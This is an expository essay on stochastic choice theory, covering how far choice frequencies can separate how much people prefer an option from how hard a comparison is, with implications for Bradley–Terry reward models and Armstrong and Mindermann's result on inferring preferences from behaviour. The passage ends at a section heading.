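# Can Choices Alone Tell a Hard Comparison from a Weak Preference?

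## Two explanations for an inconsistent choice

A person offered the same two options twice may choose differently each time. Stochastic choice theory, a field of economics and mathematical psychology, assigns each choice a probability and examines how much we can infer from those probabilities about what the person wants. Economists use it to forecast demand and to estimate what people gain or lose from a policy. AI developers use one of its simplest models to turn people's judgments of a system's answers into a score, then train the system to give answers that score higher.

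Suppose someone picks one option over another 60% of the time. The two may be worth nearly the same to her, so small influences can change her choice. Or the first may be much better for her, but so hard to compare with the second that she often fails to see it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives health insurance as a case where the second explanation is plausible, because plans differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services, and a buyer can waver between two plans even though one suits her better.

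### How often people change their answers

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed participants 50 pairs of monetary gambles, each pair four times, and at the end played out one of each participant's choices for real money. Across any two showings of a pair, participants made the same choice 80.7% of the time. If every pair had the same choice probability and the showings were independent, this would mean participants picked their favourite about 89% of the time. Changing the order of the questions made no difference, so the question people had just answered probably wasn't what made them inconsistent. In the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*, Strzalecki (2025) calls the share of reversals substantial whether the trials are days or only minutes apart.

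Participants in the gambling experiment were more consistent when the expected values of the two gambles (their average payouts) were further apart. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with subjective values. They used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate how much each participant valued money and risk. In 37 other pairs, choices were least consistent where the estimated values were closest. Psychologists have documented this "strength of preference" effect for over a century, and it is the main evidence for the first explanation. It doesn't rule out the second, because closeness in value may not be the only cause of inconsistency.

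The word "hard" causes some confusion here because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use it for choices between options that are close in value. They reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sorted its lottery pairs into hard and easy ones, and found that the hard pairs were those with tiny value differences. Difficulty in the second explanation is separate from closeness in value, and can be large however far apart the values are.

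In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo that isolates the effect of a hard comparison. Prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal to each other in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but 67% of the time against the rectangle of a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. Area is not a preference, but with area the experimenters knew the true difference and did not have to infer it from the choices.

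The same idea applies to preferences, as in a story that He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, the same as the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still cannot decide between the better bicycle and the pony, but when she has to choose between the two bicycles, she takes the better one at once. The improvements add very little value, but they settle the choice because the bicycles are otherwise identical.

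### From values to choice frequencies

The *choice frequency* ρ(x,y) is the probability that a person chooses x when the options are x and y, so ρ(y,x) = 1 − ρ(x,y). The value of x to the chooser is u(x). The *value difference* u(x) − u(y) is how much better x is than y by the chooser's own preferences.

A random-utility model connects the two by adding noise. On each occasion the person acts on u(x) + ε(x) and u(y) + ε(y), where the ε terms are random disturbances that she draws afresh every time, and takes whichever sum is larger. She therefore picks x exactly when

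ε(y) − ε(x) < u(x) − u(y),

and the choice frequency is the probability that the noise on the left falls short of the value difference on the right. With equal values that probability is one half. As x pulls ahead, the noise overturns its lead less and less often.

The increasing function that performs this conversion is the *link function*, F. It treats the two options alike, which means F(−t) = 1 − F(t) and F(0) = ½. Its exact shape depends on the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model. Independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with convenient algebra, gives the logistic function:

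F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This function takes the value 0.73 at t = 1, 0.88 at t = 2 and 0.98 at t = 4.

In *Boltzmann choice*, which economists call logit, the choice frequency is the logistic function of the value difference times a single number β, the rationality parameter:

ρ(x,y) = F(β[u(x) − u(y)]).

At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows, her probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. Boltzmann choice also applies to more than two options. Its two-option form is the *Bradley–Terry model*, the standard model for fitting a reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons to score an AI system's answers.

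Boltzmann choice has one β for every pair of options, so it has no way to express that bicycles are easy to compare with each other and hard to compare with ponies. The more general model divides the value difference by a number that belongs to the pair:

ρ(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y)).

The *comparison difficulty*, c(x,y), is the amount of noise specific to comparing x with y. It is positive and does not depend on the order of the options. When every pair has the same c, the formula reduces to Boltzmann choice with β = 1/c. A larger c pushes the choice frequency towards one half but never past it, so people still choose the better option more often than not. Si gives the example of a laptop buyer, who can easily choose between two machines that differ only in colour but finds it much harder when brand, operating system, speed and storage all differ. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on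 inferring preferences from response times, uses the same ratio to allow for sources of difficulty other than the value difference.

The general formula is in a way older than the special case. Around 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, studied how physical differences translate into felt ones. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled each option's effect on the chooser as a normally distributed quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. In his model, choice frequency depends on the average difference between the two effects divided by the standard deviation of that difference, which can vary from pair to pair. Thurstone's model therefore already included comparison difficulty, as He and Natenzon point out. Duncan Luce's 1959 model, which is equivalent to logit, left it out and was far simpler to handle. Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine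 how he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to devise a practical way of fitting such models to data. Logit became widely used in applied economics. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed the ratio with a general c in 1976.

### Slips and deliberate mixing

People also err in ways that have nothing to do with the options. They press the wrong key or lose concentration. Suppose a rater answers at random on a share s of all questions, whatever the question is. Her choice frequency becomes

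(1 − s) × F([u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y)) + s/2.

With s at 10%, no option can win more than 95% of the time in any pair. Slips lower this maximum equally for every pair, whereas comparison difficulty affects only some pairs. A rater who always knew her favourite and erred only through slips would choose it equally often in every pair.

Questions with an obvious answer give some idea of how common slips are. Spicer and colleagues included three pairs in which one gamble was clearly superior, and excluded the 11 of their 166 participants who failed to choose it in at least 10 of 12 showings. But an odd answer to an easy question need not be a slip. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people the same problems twenty times. In each of four domains, nearly 70% of them varied their choice in at least one problem, and this held even for problems where one option dominated the other. The researchers attribute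 this to a taste for randomising, because 52% of people varied their choices in all four domains and 17% never did.

If a taste for deliberate randomising were general, an inconsistent choice would need a third explanation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested for it by letting participants randomise openly, and found that the mixtures they asked for did not match the proportions in their own repeated choices. In a further experiment, participants who could pay for a coin toss to decide for them did so only 4.5% of the time. Some people evidently mix on purpose, but this seems a poor explanation for most everyday inconsistency.

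### Three answers to a maths question

An example with fixed numbers makes the two main explanations easier to compare. Raters judge three answers to the same maths question, seeing two at a time and picking the better one:

- A is plainly written, and its proof is wrong.
- B is well laid out, and its proof is wrong.
- C is plainly written, and its proof is right.

Raters choose B over A 88% of the time, C over A 62% of the time and C over B 59% of the time.

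The example stipulates the true values and difficulties behind these figures. The raters value A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, so they care a little about layout and a great deal about whether the proof works. A and B differ only in layout, which anyone can see at a glance, and the difficulty of comparing them is 0.5. Comparing either of them with C requires checking a proof, and the difficulty is 8. The link function is logistic.

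| Pair | Value difference | Comparison difficulty | Ratio | Choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| C over A | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| C over B | 3 | 8 | 0.375 | 59% |

An analyst who collects the judgments sees only the last column. The example also assumes that raters never make mistakes and that they all share the same values, so the frequency across many raters equals the frequency for one rater who answers many times. Real raters differ in taste, and a group in which 62% always prefer C and 38% always prefer A would also choose C 62% of the time.

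### What hangs on the difference

It matters which explanation holds, partly because it determines how much people lose by their errors. Raters pick A over C 38% of the time, and each time they give up 4 units of value, an average loss of about 1.5 units per choice. If instead A and C were easy to compare, with a difficulty of 1, and C were better by only half a unit, raters would still choose C 62% of the time, but the average loss would be about 0.19 units, an eighth as much. Si makes the same point about consumers generally, that they can lose much more from mistakes than the standard models imply when comparisons are difficult. A regulator deciding whether to make insurers present their plans in a common format would want to know which case applies, because simplifying the comparison helps a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

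The same question arises for systems that learn from human judgments. A reward model that treats all comparisons as equally hard assigns a large value difference to the 88% result and a small one to the 62% result. In the example, the 62% result reflects the larger difference, because the raters value a correct proof four times as much as a good layout.

### When data can settle a quantity

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. If they only narrow it to a range or an ordering, the quantity is *partially identified*. Sampling error is a separate problem that comes from having limited data. With 100 judgments of C against A, the observed share could easily be 57% or 67% when the true frequency is 62%. Collecting more judgments can make this error as small as we like, but it can't determine the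 value of a quantity that isn't identified.

The zero point of the value scale is a simple example of something choices cannot determine. Adding 10 to the value of every answer, so that A, B and C are worth 10, 11 and 14, changes no value difference and no choice frequency, so even a million raters could not establish whether A is worth 0 or 10. This does no harm, because no choice between the answers depends on the zero point. The size of a value difference matters much more, but a single choice frequency depends only on the ratio of that difference to the difficulty.

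## One pair of options: a choice frequency fixes only a ratio

Take the general formula, ρ(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y)), and multiply both the value difference and the comparison difficulty by the same positive number k. The k's cancel:

F(k[u(x) − u(y)] / [k c(x,y)]) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y)).

The choice frequency stays the same if the value difference and the difficulty change by the same factor. An analyst can learn only this frequency from repeated choices between x and y, so no number of them will separate the value difference from the difficulty.

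They do determine the ratio, as long as the analyst knows F. Because F is strictly increasing, each frequency corresponds to exactly one ratio. For the logistic function it is

[u(x) − u(y)] / c(x,y) = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

Raters choose C, the plain answer with the right proof, over A, the plain answer with the wrong one, 62% of the time. The ratio of the value difference to the difficulty is therefore ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, or 0.5 if the frequency is not rounded. In the example, the true value difference is 4 and the true difficulty is 8, but a difference of 0.5 with a difficulty of 1, or 40 with a difficulty of 80, would produce the same frequency.

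Even the ratio depends on what the analyst assumes about the noise. A choice frequency of 62% implies a ratio of 0.49 with a logistic link function, but about 0.31 with a normal one. If the analyst assumes that raters answer at random on 10% of questions, the logistic ratio rises to 0.55.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Multiplying every value and every difficulty by 8 only changes the unit of measurement. The lecture notes *Identification in Econometrics* show this for the probit model, where even unlimited data identify the weights that people put on an option's attributes only after division by σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Researchers then usually set σ to 1. This convention is safe if σ is the same in every choice, but if σ varies, it wrongly assumes that people's choices are all equally noisy.

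In the maths example, B is worth 1 more than A, so the value of a good layout is the unit. If C is worth 4 more than A, a correct proof is worth four times as much to the raters as a good layout. If C is worth 0.5 more than A, a correct proof is worth half as much as a good layout. The 62% choice frequency is consistent with both, although they are different claims about what the raters want.

### What the mistakes cost

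When x is the better option, the expected loss per choice is the probability of a mistake times what the mistake costs:

L = (1 − ρ) × [u(x) − u(y)].

For C against A, this gives the two losses already mentioned: about 1.5 if the value difference is 4, and 0.19 if it is 0.5. Substituting the logistic ratio for the value difference gives

L = c × (1 − ρ) × ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The analyst can compute the factor multiplying c from the choice frequency. At 62% it is 0.19, so the loss is 0.19 times a difficulty she does not know. The loss has no upper limit unless she can argue on other grounds that the value difference is at most V, in which case the loss is at most 0.38V.

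Suppose she assumes that every comparison is as easy as A against B, which has a difficulty of 0.5. She calculates a loss of 0.12 per choice between A and B and 0.09 per choice between A and C, and concludes that raters' mistakes about layout cause slightly more loss than their mistakes about proofs. The loss from mistakes about proofs is actually more than twelve times the loss from mistakes about layout.

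People also don't necessarily lose the most when their choice frequencies are near one half. At a fixed difficulty, the average loss from mistakes is greatest when people choose the better option about 78% of the time. They make more mistakes closer to 50% but lose little from each, while the larger mistakes closer to 100% are rare.

### Noise of any shape

So far the link function has treated the two options alike, with F(0) = ½. This is an assumption about the noise, and without it the analyst cannot tell even which option is preferred.

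If we assume only that the noise averages out to zero, a chooser can pick the worse option more often than the better one. Suppose x seems better to her than y by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and worse by 2 units on the other 40%. She picks x 60% of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so x is worse on average.

If x seems worse by b instead of by 2, the average changes from −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4b, which can be any number below 0.6, depending on b. Raising the 1 can make the average 0.6 or any higher number. A 60% frequency is therefore compatible with any value difference, positive or negative.

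In *Time will tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer state the general result that, without restrictions on the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. They do not present the result as new, and describe it as well known to specialists but rarely stated. Their noise distributions have no gaps. The two-point example has a gap between −2 and 1, but spreading a little probability across it removes the gap without changing the conclusion.

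Watching how choices change with the options' attributes doesn't help, by an argument in *Identification in Econometrics*. Suppose the attributes are given any weights, right or wrong. For each combination of attributes, one can put just enough of the noise on one side of the threshold to reproduce the observed frequency, and place the rest far enough out to make the noise average zero. Even the wrong weights then fit the data perfectly.

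*Time will tell* gives an example in which lopsided noise arises naturally. A person chooses between a safe payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α measures her appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. She takes the gamble when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. The gamble's advantage in utility ranges from −0.83 to +2.31 and averages about +0.05, so the gamble has the higher average utility even though she picks the safe payment 60% of the time.

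It is debatable whether the gamble is better for her. The figure of +0.05 averages utilities across different values of α, which assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing when she is cautious as when she is bold. We could instead average the sure payment she would accept in place of the gamble on each occasion. Over the same range of α, that average is about 0.88, less than the safe payment of 1, so by this measure her more frequent choice is the better one. The two measures rank the options differently on average, but they give the same ranking on each occasion. This is one reason to work with the median of the noise instead of its mean.

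### Noise with a median of zero

Noise has a median of zero if it is as likely to favour one option as the other, as any noise distributed symmetrically around zero is. If x is better than y, x wins whenever the noise favours x, and also when it favours y by less than the value difference. So x wins more than half the time, and ρ(x,y) is above one half exactly when u(x) is above u(y). The noise in the +1 and −2 example has a median of +1.2 rather than zero, because it is +1.2 on 60% of occasions when measured from the average of −0.2.

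The assumption is, in effect, that people choose what they prefer more often than not. It fails if they tend to err in one direction. If a tidy layout led raters to overlook the flaw in B's proof six times out of ten, they might choose B over C most of the time while still caring far more about proofs than about layout. An analyst whose model allows every kind of systematic error can infer even less from the choices.

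The economist Charles Manski built a statistical method on the median assumption, in work that culminated in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985). Under this assumption, the spread and shape of the noise can differ in any way from one choice to the next, as long as its median stays at zero. Manski showed that choices can still reveal how much weight people put on one attribute relative to another.

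For example, a commuter can travel by car or bus. The car saves 20 minutes but costs p pounds more. If a minute is worth w pounds to him, the value difference is 20w − p, and he takes the car more than half the time exactly when p is below 20w. If the frequency crosses one half at an extra cost of £4, a minute is worth 20 pence to him. The noise might be large at £2 and small at £6, but this doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the crossing point.

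Finding the crossing point requires a lot of variation in price. Manski's proof requires an attribute that varies continuously and can take arbitrarily large values, whatever the values of the other attributes. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that no actual data set can meet this condition, because it contains only a finite set of points. If the analyst saw only that the commuter usually took the car at £3 and the bus at £5, she could conclude only that a minute is worth between 15 and 25 pence. The value of a minute is then partially identified. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, find that Manski's own estimator loses its attractive properties in such cases. The estimator works under his conditions, but its error shrinks only with the cube root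 of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many observations.

The median assumption is equivalent to the ratio formula with a separate difficulty for every pair. Shakeeb Khan proved the econometric version of this in *Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions* (2013). "Heteroskedastic" means the spread of the noise varies from one choice to another. Khan showed that choice data cannot distinguish a model with median-zero noise from a probit or logit model whose noise has an unrestricted scale.

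The reason is short. Take any values u, and any choice frequencies that favour the better option in every pair. Let r(x,y) be the ratio that corresponds to the frequency ρ(x,y) under the chosen link function, and set

c(x,y) = [u(x) − u(y)] / r(x,y).

The value difference and r(x,y) have the same sign, so the difficulty is positive, and the formula reproduces the frequency exactly. (If two options are equally good, the frequency is one half and any difficulty fits.) The choice of link function doesn't affect the fit, because changing the link only changes the difficulties. With a value difference of 4, a frequency of 62% gives a difficulty of about 8 under the logistic link and about 13 under the normal one.

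This can be useful to someone who wants to know only the weights, not the noise. Blevins and Khan (2013), in *Distribution-Free Estimation of Heteroskedastic Binary Response Models in Stata*, simulated 2,000 choices that depended on two attributes with weights of 0.3 and 1. The noise was uniformly distributed, with a spread that varied with both attributes. They fitted a model with a normal link, which was the wrong shape, and a flexible spread. They fixed the larger weight at 1 and estimated the other at 0.29, with a standard error of 0.04. When they let the spread vary in more complicated ways, the estimate was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.09. This is a single simulated data set, but it shows that the relative weight can be recovered when neither the shape nor the spread of the noise is known.

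The three maths answers have no price or other attribute that the analyst can adjust until raters are evenly split. If every pair has its own difficulty, she learns only that C is better than B and B is better than A. Values of 0, 1 and 1.01 for A, B and C reproduce the three frequencies as well as the true values of 0, 1 and 4. The difficulties would then be 0.5 for A and B, 2.02 for A and C, and 0.027 for B and C.

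### The same noise for every pair

To estimate value differences from these frequencies, the analyst can assume that every pair is equally difficult, which makes the differences proportional to the ratios. B's 88% against A gives a ratio of 2 and C's 62% against A gives 0.5, so she concludes that a good layout is worth four times as much as a correct proof. In the example, a correct proof is actually worth four times as much as a good layout, so her estimate of their relative worth is off by a factor of sixteen. Without data on B against C, she would also have wrongly predicted that raters prefer B.

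Her conclusion that one difference is four times the other depends on the logistic shape as well as on the common difficulty. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) leave the link function open and assume only that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. A frequency above one half then shows which option is preferred, and a higher frequency shows a stronger preference. The data contain no further information about strength, because any strictly increasing link function that treats the two options alike preserves the order of strengths.

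They illustrate this with three promotions on a computer: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and a sure $25. They suppose that buyers maximise expected utility and differ only in a number r, which is positive for people who avoid risk and negative for people who seek it. A risk-seeking buyer with r = −0.4 prefers the sure $25 to the $100 gamble with strength 19.0, the $40 gamble to the $100 gamble with strength 17.1, and the sure $25 to the $40 gamble with strength 1.9. For a risk-averse buyer with r = 0.8, the same three strengths are 3.7, 1.9 and 1.8. The strengths fall in the same order for both buyers, so choice frequencies in that order cannot show whether a buyer seeks risk or avoids it.

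An analyst who fits a probit model to enough of these choices may still get a narrow confidence interval for r and conclude that the buyer is risk-averse. The interval reflects sampling error but not uncertainty about whether the noise is normally distributed.

How precisely the order determines r depends on where r lies. Without ties, the three promotions can produce eight different orders. One of them narrows r to between −0.658 and −0.607, while the order the two buyers share allows any value from −0.465 to 1.017. A tie can determine a single value of r. If a buyer chooses the sure $25 over the $40 gamble exactly as often as the $40 gamble over the $100 gamble, and both more than half the time, r must be about 1.017, because a strictly increasing link gives equal frequencies only to equal strengths. Manski's crossing point is similar, because a frequency of one half means equal values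 whatever the spread of the noise.

When the options have measured attributes, as in the commuter's case, we may also be able to estimate the shape of the noise. *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (Cosslett, 1983) shows how to estimate the noise distribution together with the weights on the attributes, provided that the distribution is the same in every choice.

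As Cavagnaro and Regenwetter note, their premise allows strength of preference to be the value difference divided by the difficulty of the comparison, not only the value difference itself. The choice frequencies then give the order of these ratios, which can differ from the order of the value differences. In the maths example, B against A has the largest ratio but the smallest value difference.

The table applies each assumption to the 62% and the 88%.

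| Assumption about the noise | What the frequencies settle | Conclusion about C against A |
|---|---|---|
| Averages to zero | Nothing | C may be better or worse |
| Median of zero, separate difficulty for each pair | Direction | C is better, by any amount |
| Same symmetric noise for all pairs, shape unknown | Order of value differences | C beats A by less than B does |
| Same noise for all pairs, logistic shape | Relative sizes | C beats A by a quarter as much as B does |

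In the example, the conclusions that rest on a common difficulty are false.

### Why the same choices cannot settle the noise assumption

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer explain in *Time will tell* why an analyst cannot use choices to check which assumption about noise is right. Noise is the gap between how an option strikes someone on a given occasion and what it is worth to her. An analyst can observe neither from choices, and any estimate of what the option is worth already relies on an assumption about the noise. They conclude that an analyst can "learn" anything at all about preferences by choosing a suitable assumption about the noise. They propose adding data on how long people take to choose.

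In one comparison of theories of risk, the result depended on the assumption about noise. Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice*, compared expected utility theory, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, with more general theories that relax this rule. When they assumed that all choices were equally noisy, the data favoured the general theories. When they let the noise vary from choice to choice, none of the general theories improved on expected utility.

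Suppose people split almost evenly between two gambles that differ a good deal in value according to expected utility. An analyst who holds the noise constant has to conclude that the values are closer than the theory implies, which counts against the theory. If she lets the noise vary, she can keep the theory and treat the pair as a hard comparison.

Buschena and Zilberman (2008) published an erratum to the paper, under the same title, reporting that a programming error had caused numerical errors, some of which affected the interpretation of the results. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence about expected utility. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter mention a later study in which the researchers reached different conclusions about people's attitudes to risk depending on whether they assumed normal or logistic noise.

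Data from several pairs can rule out some combinations of assumptions. In the maths example, raters choose B over A more often than they choose C over A. If all comparisons were equally hard, B would have to be worth more than C, and raters would choose B over C more than half the time. Instead, they choose C 59% of the time. If the analyst is sure that raters have one stable set of values and usually choose what they prefer, she can reject the assumption that all comparisons are equally hard. But she could instead keep that assumption and suppose that a tidy layout impresses raters more when they compare B with A than when they compare B with C. The three frequencies fit both explanations equally well.

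## The no-free-lunch theorem, and what a prior can add

Any explanation of the raters' choices combines a claim about what they want with a claim about how those wants lead to choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether we can separate the two by observing behaviour, without assuming anything about either. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption because people also make systematic mistakes, such as letting an irrelevant number affect how much they will pay for something.

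### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person moves through a series of states and takes an action in each. A *policy*, π, lists the action she takes in each state. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. The *planner*, p, is a function that turns her reward function into a policy, so p(R) is how she behaves if R is what she wants. The planner includes all her skill, carelessness and bias.

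A planner–reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. An observer who knows π can rule out every incompatible pair, but can't rule out any compatible pair from the person's behaviour alone.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The name "no free lunch" comes from a family of results showing that no method succeeds without assumptions about the problem.

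The theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and environment, so it concerns identification, not sampling error. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but this one can remain because an agent with an unknown planner may be making mistakes in all of them.

The policies in the theorem are also deterministic, but the raters choose C over A only 62% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that their setting can emulate pseudo-random policies. A computer's random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. If the state includes that number and a count of the questions so far, "C on the first occasion, C on the second, A on the third" is a deterministic policy. We could also let planners output choice frequencies. The one-line proof still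 works, using a planner that outputs 88%, 62% and 59% whatever the raters value.

### Half of the worst possible loss

An AI system that pursues the wrong reward function may collect less true reward than it could have. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the true reward it collects and the most that any policy could collect. For a bound on regret, the paper relies on Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that observe their reward through a channel that may distort it, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward.

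The proof matches every possible world with a mirror world. If an outcome has a true reward of r in one, it has a true reward of 1 − r in the other. The distortion also differs, so that the agent observes the same thing in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

Let M be the most that any policy can collect in the original world, and m the least. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the best policy collects t − m, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible regret.

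Armstrong and Mindermann replace the unknown distortion with an unknown planner. Suppose a system has to show a user either A or C, and knows that one is worth 1 to him and the other 0, but not which. Tossing a coin loses half a unit on average, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. The bound is one half, although the paper's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal.

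In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this theorem. The reviewer saw little new in applying it to preferences and advised the authors to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

### Simple explanations that are wrong

It is hardly surprising that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards if the planner can be anything. The usual remedy for such results is to favour simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

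- The indifferent pair: the reward is zero for everything, and the planner outputs π regardless. The raters want nothing and just happen to choose as they do.
- The greedy pair: the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The raters want only to make the choices they make.
- The anti-greedy pair: the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. The raters want to avoid every choice they make, and never manage to.

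*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses much the same construction as the greedy pair to show that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so each is close to the minimum complexity.

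Every pair also has a reversed version. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p and −R produce exactly the same behaviour as p and R. In the maths example, A, B and C would be worth 0, −1 and −4, and the raters would tend to pick the answer they like less. The reversed pair's description is longer only by two changes of sign.

The paper also considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. It doesn't exclude the other two pairs either, if the planner can read the code of the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But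 a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet this requirement, because it spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

### How much of this is proved

These pairs are provably compatible with the policy, but their simplicity depends partly on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, a contrived language could encode the true pair as the single character 0 and make all other pairs extremely long.

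To deal with this, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any compatible pair into one of the absurd pairs, or into its own reverse, adds at most c to the length of the program. They count a pair among the simplest if its complexity is within c of the minimum. They can then prove in a few lines that the absurd pairs are among the simplest and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The claim that sensible languages have a small c remains informal. It rests on the observation that operations such as "take the largest" and "change the sign" are short programs in ordinary languages.

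Even a small c can matter, because a common simplicity prior gives an object with a complexity of K bits a weight of 2^(−K). A pair that is 10 bits longer is therefore about 1,000 times less probable. This could favour either the true pair or its reverse. Reversing a pair twice restores the original, so the construction does not show which is shorter. A NeurIPS reviewer had a related complaint about a constant in an earlier draft. The number of pairs that counted as simple grew exponentially with that constant, and the draft gave no upper bound.

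The paper's last claim, that any sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. The paper argues that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

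These arguments show that a sensible pair is complex, but the simplest program that generates human behaviour may be just as complex. That program might work by representing what the person wants and then applying her biases, in which case the sensible pair would be the simplest. The paper's better argument is that a sensible pair contains information beyond the behaviour, because one can use it to calculate how large a mistake the person makes in each situation. If there were a short way to calculate this from behaviour alone, the argument would fail. Even then, simplicity would give no reason to prefer the sensible pair to its reverse.

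Someone who wants to help a person needs to know which part of an explanation is the goal and which part is the mistakes, but any compatible explanation is enough to predict what will happen, whatever it attributes to each part. This difference answers another possible objection, that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could have an absurd explanation in which the laws are just a list of everything that ever happens.

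### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these beliefs from observation. They see this as a case of David Hume's claim that what ought to be does not follow from what is. People evidently make such assumptions, since they judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree.

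An example in the paper's appendix shows how little a single choice may reveal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confident play that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could inspect her reasoning, we could check whether it depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would first need to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for. In practice we would watch how she plays other hands, for instance when she knows Bob's cards. The paper accepts that we would do this, but points out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret what other people do.

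The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar view without the formalism in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open. His main argument is that a more accurate model is better for predicting people, but a perfectly accurate one only imitates them, mistakes included. To do better than people, a system needs a model of their mistakes so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to leave out, and predictive accuracy doesn't provide one.

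*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) provides some experimental support for this. It simulated demonstrators with known biases and compared their behaviour with Boltzmann choice. Boltzmann choice closely matched the behaviour of short-sighted demonstrators under some reward functions, but a close match did not guarantee that fitting β would recover the true reward.

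Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. In the example, the simplest model of the raters' errors assumes that every pair is equally hard to compare. It gets the relative worth of layout and proofs badly wrong, even though the raters are free of bias and judging answers to a maths question might seem narrow enough for the exception to apply.

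### Assuming that people are roughly rational

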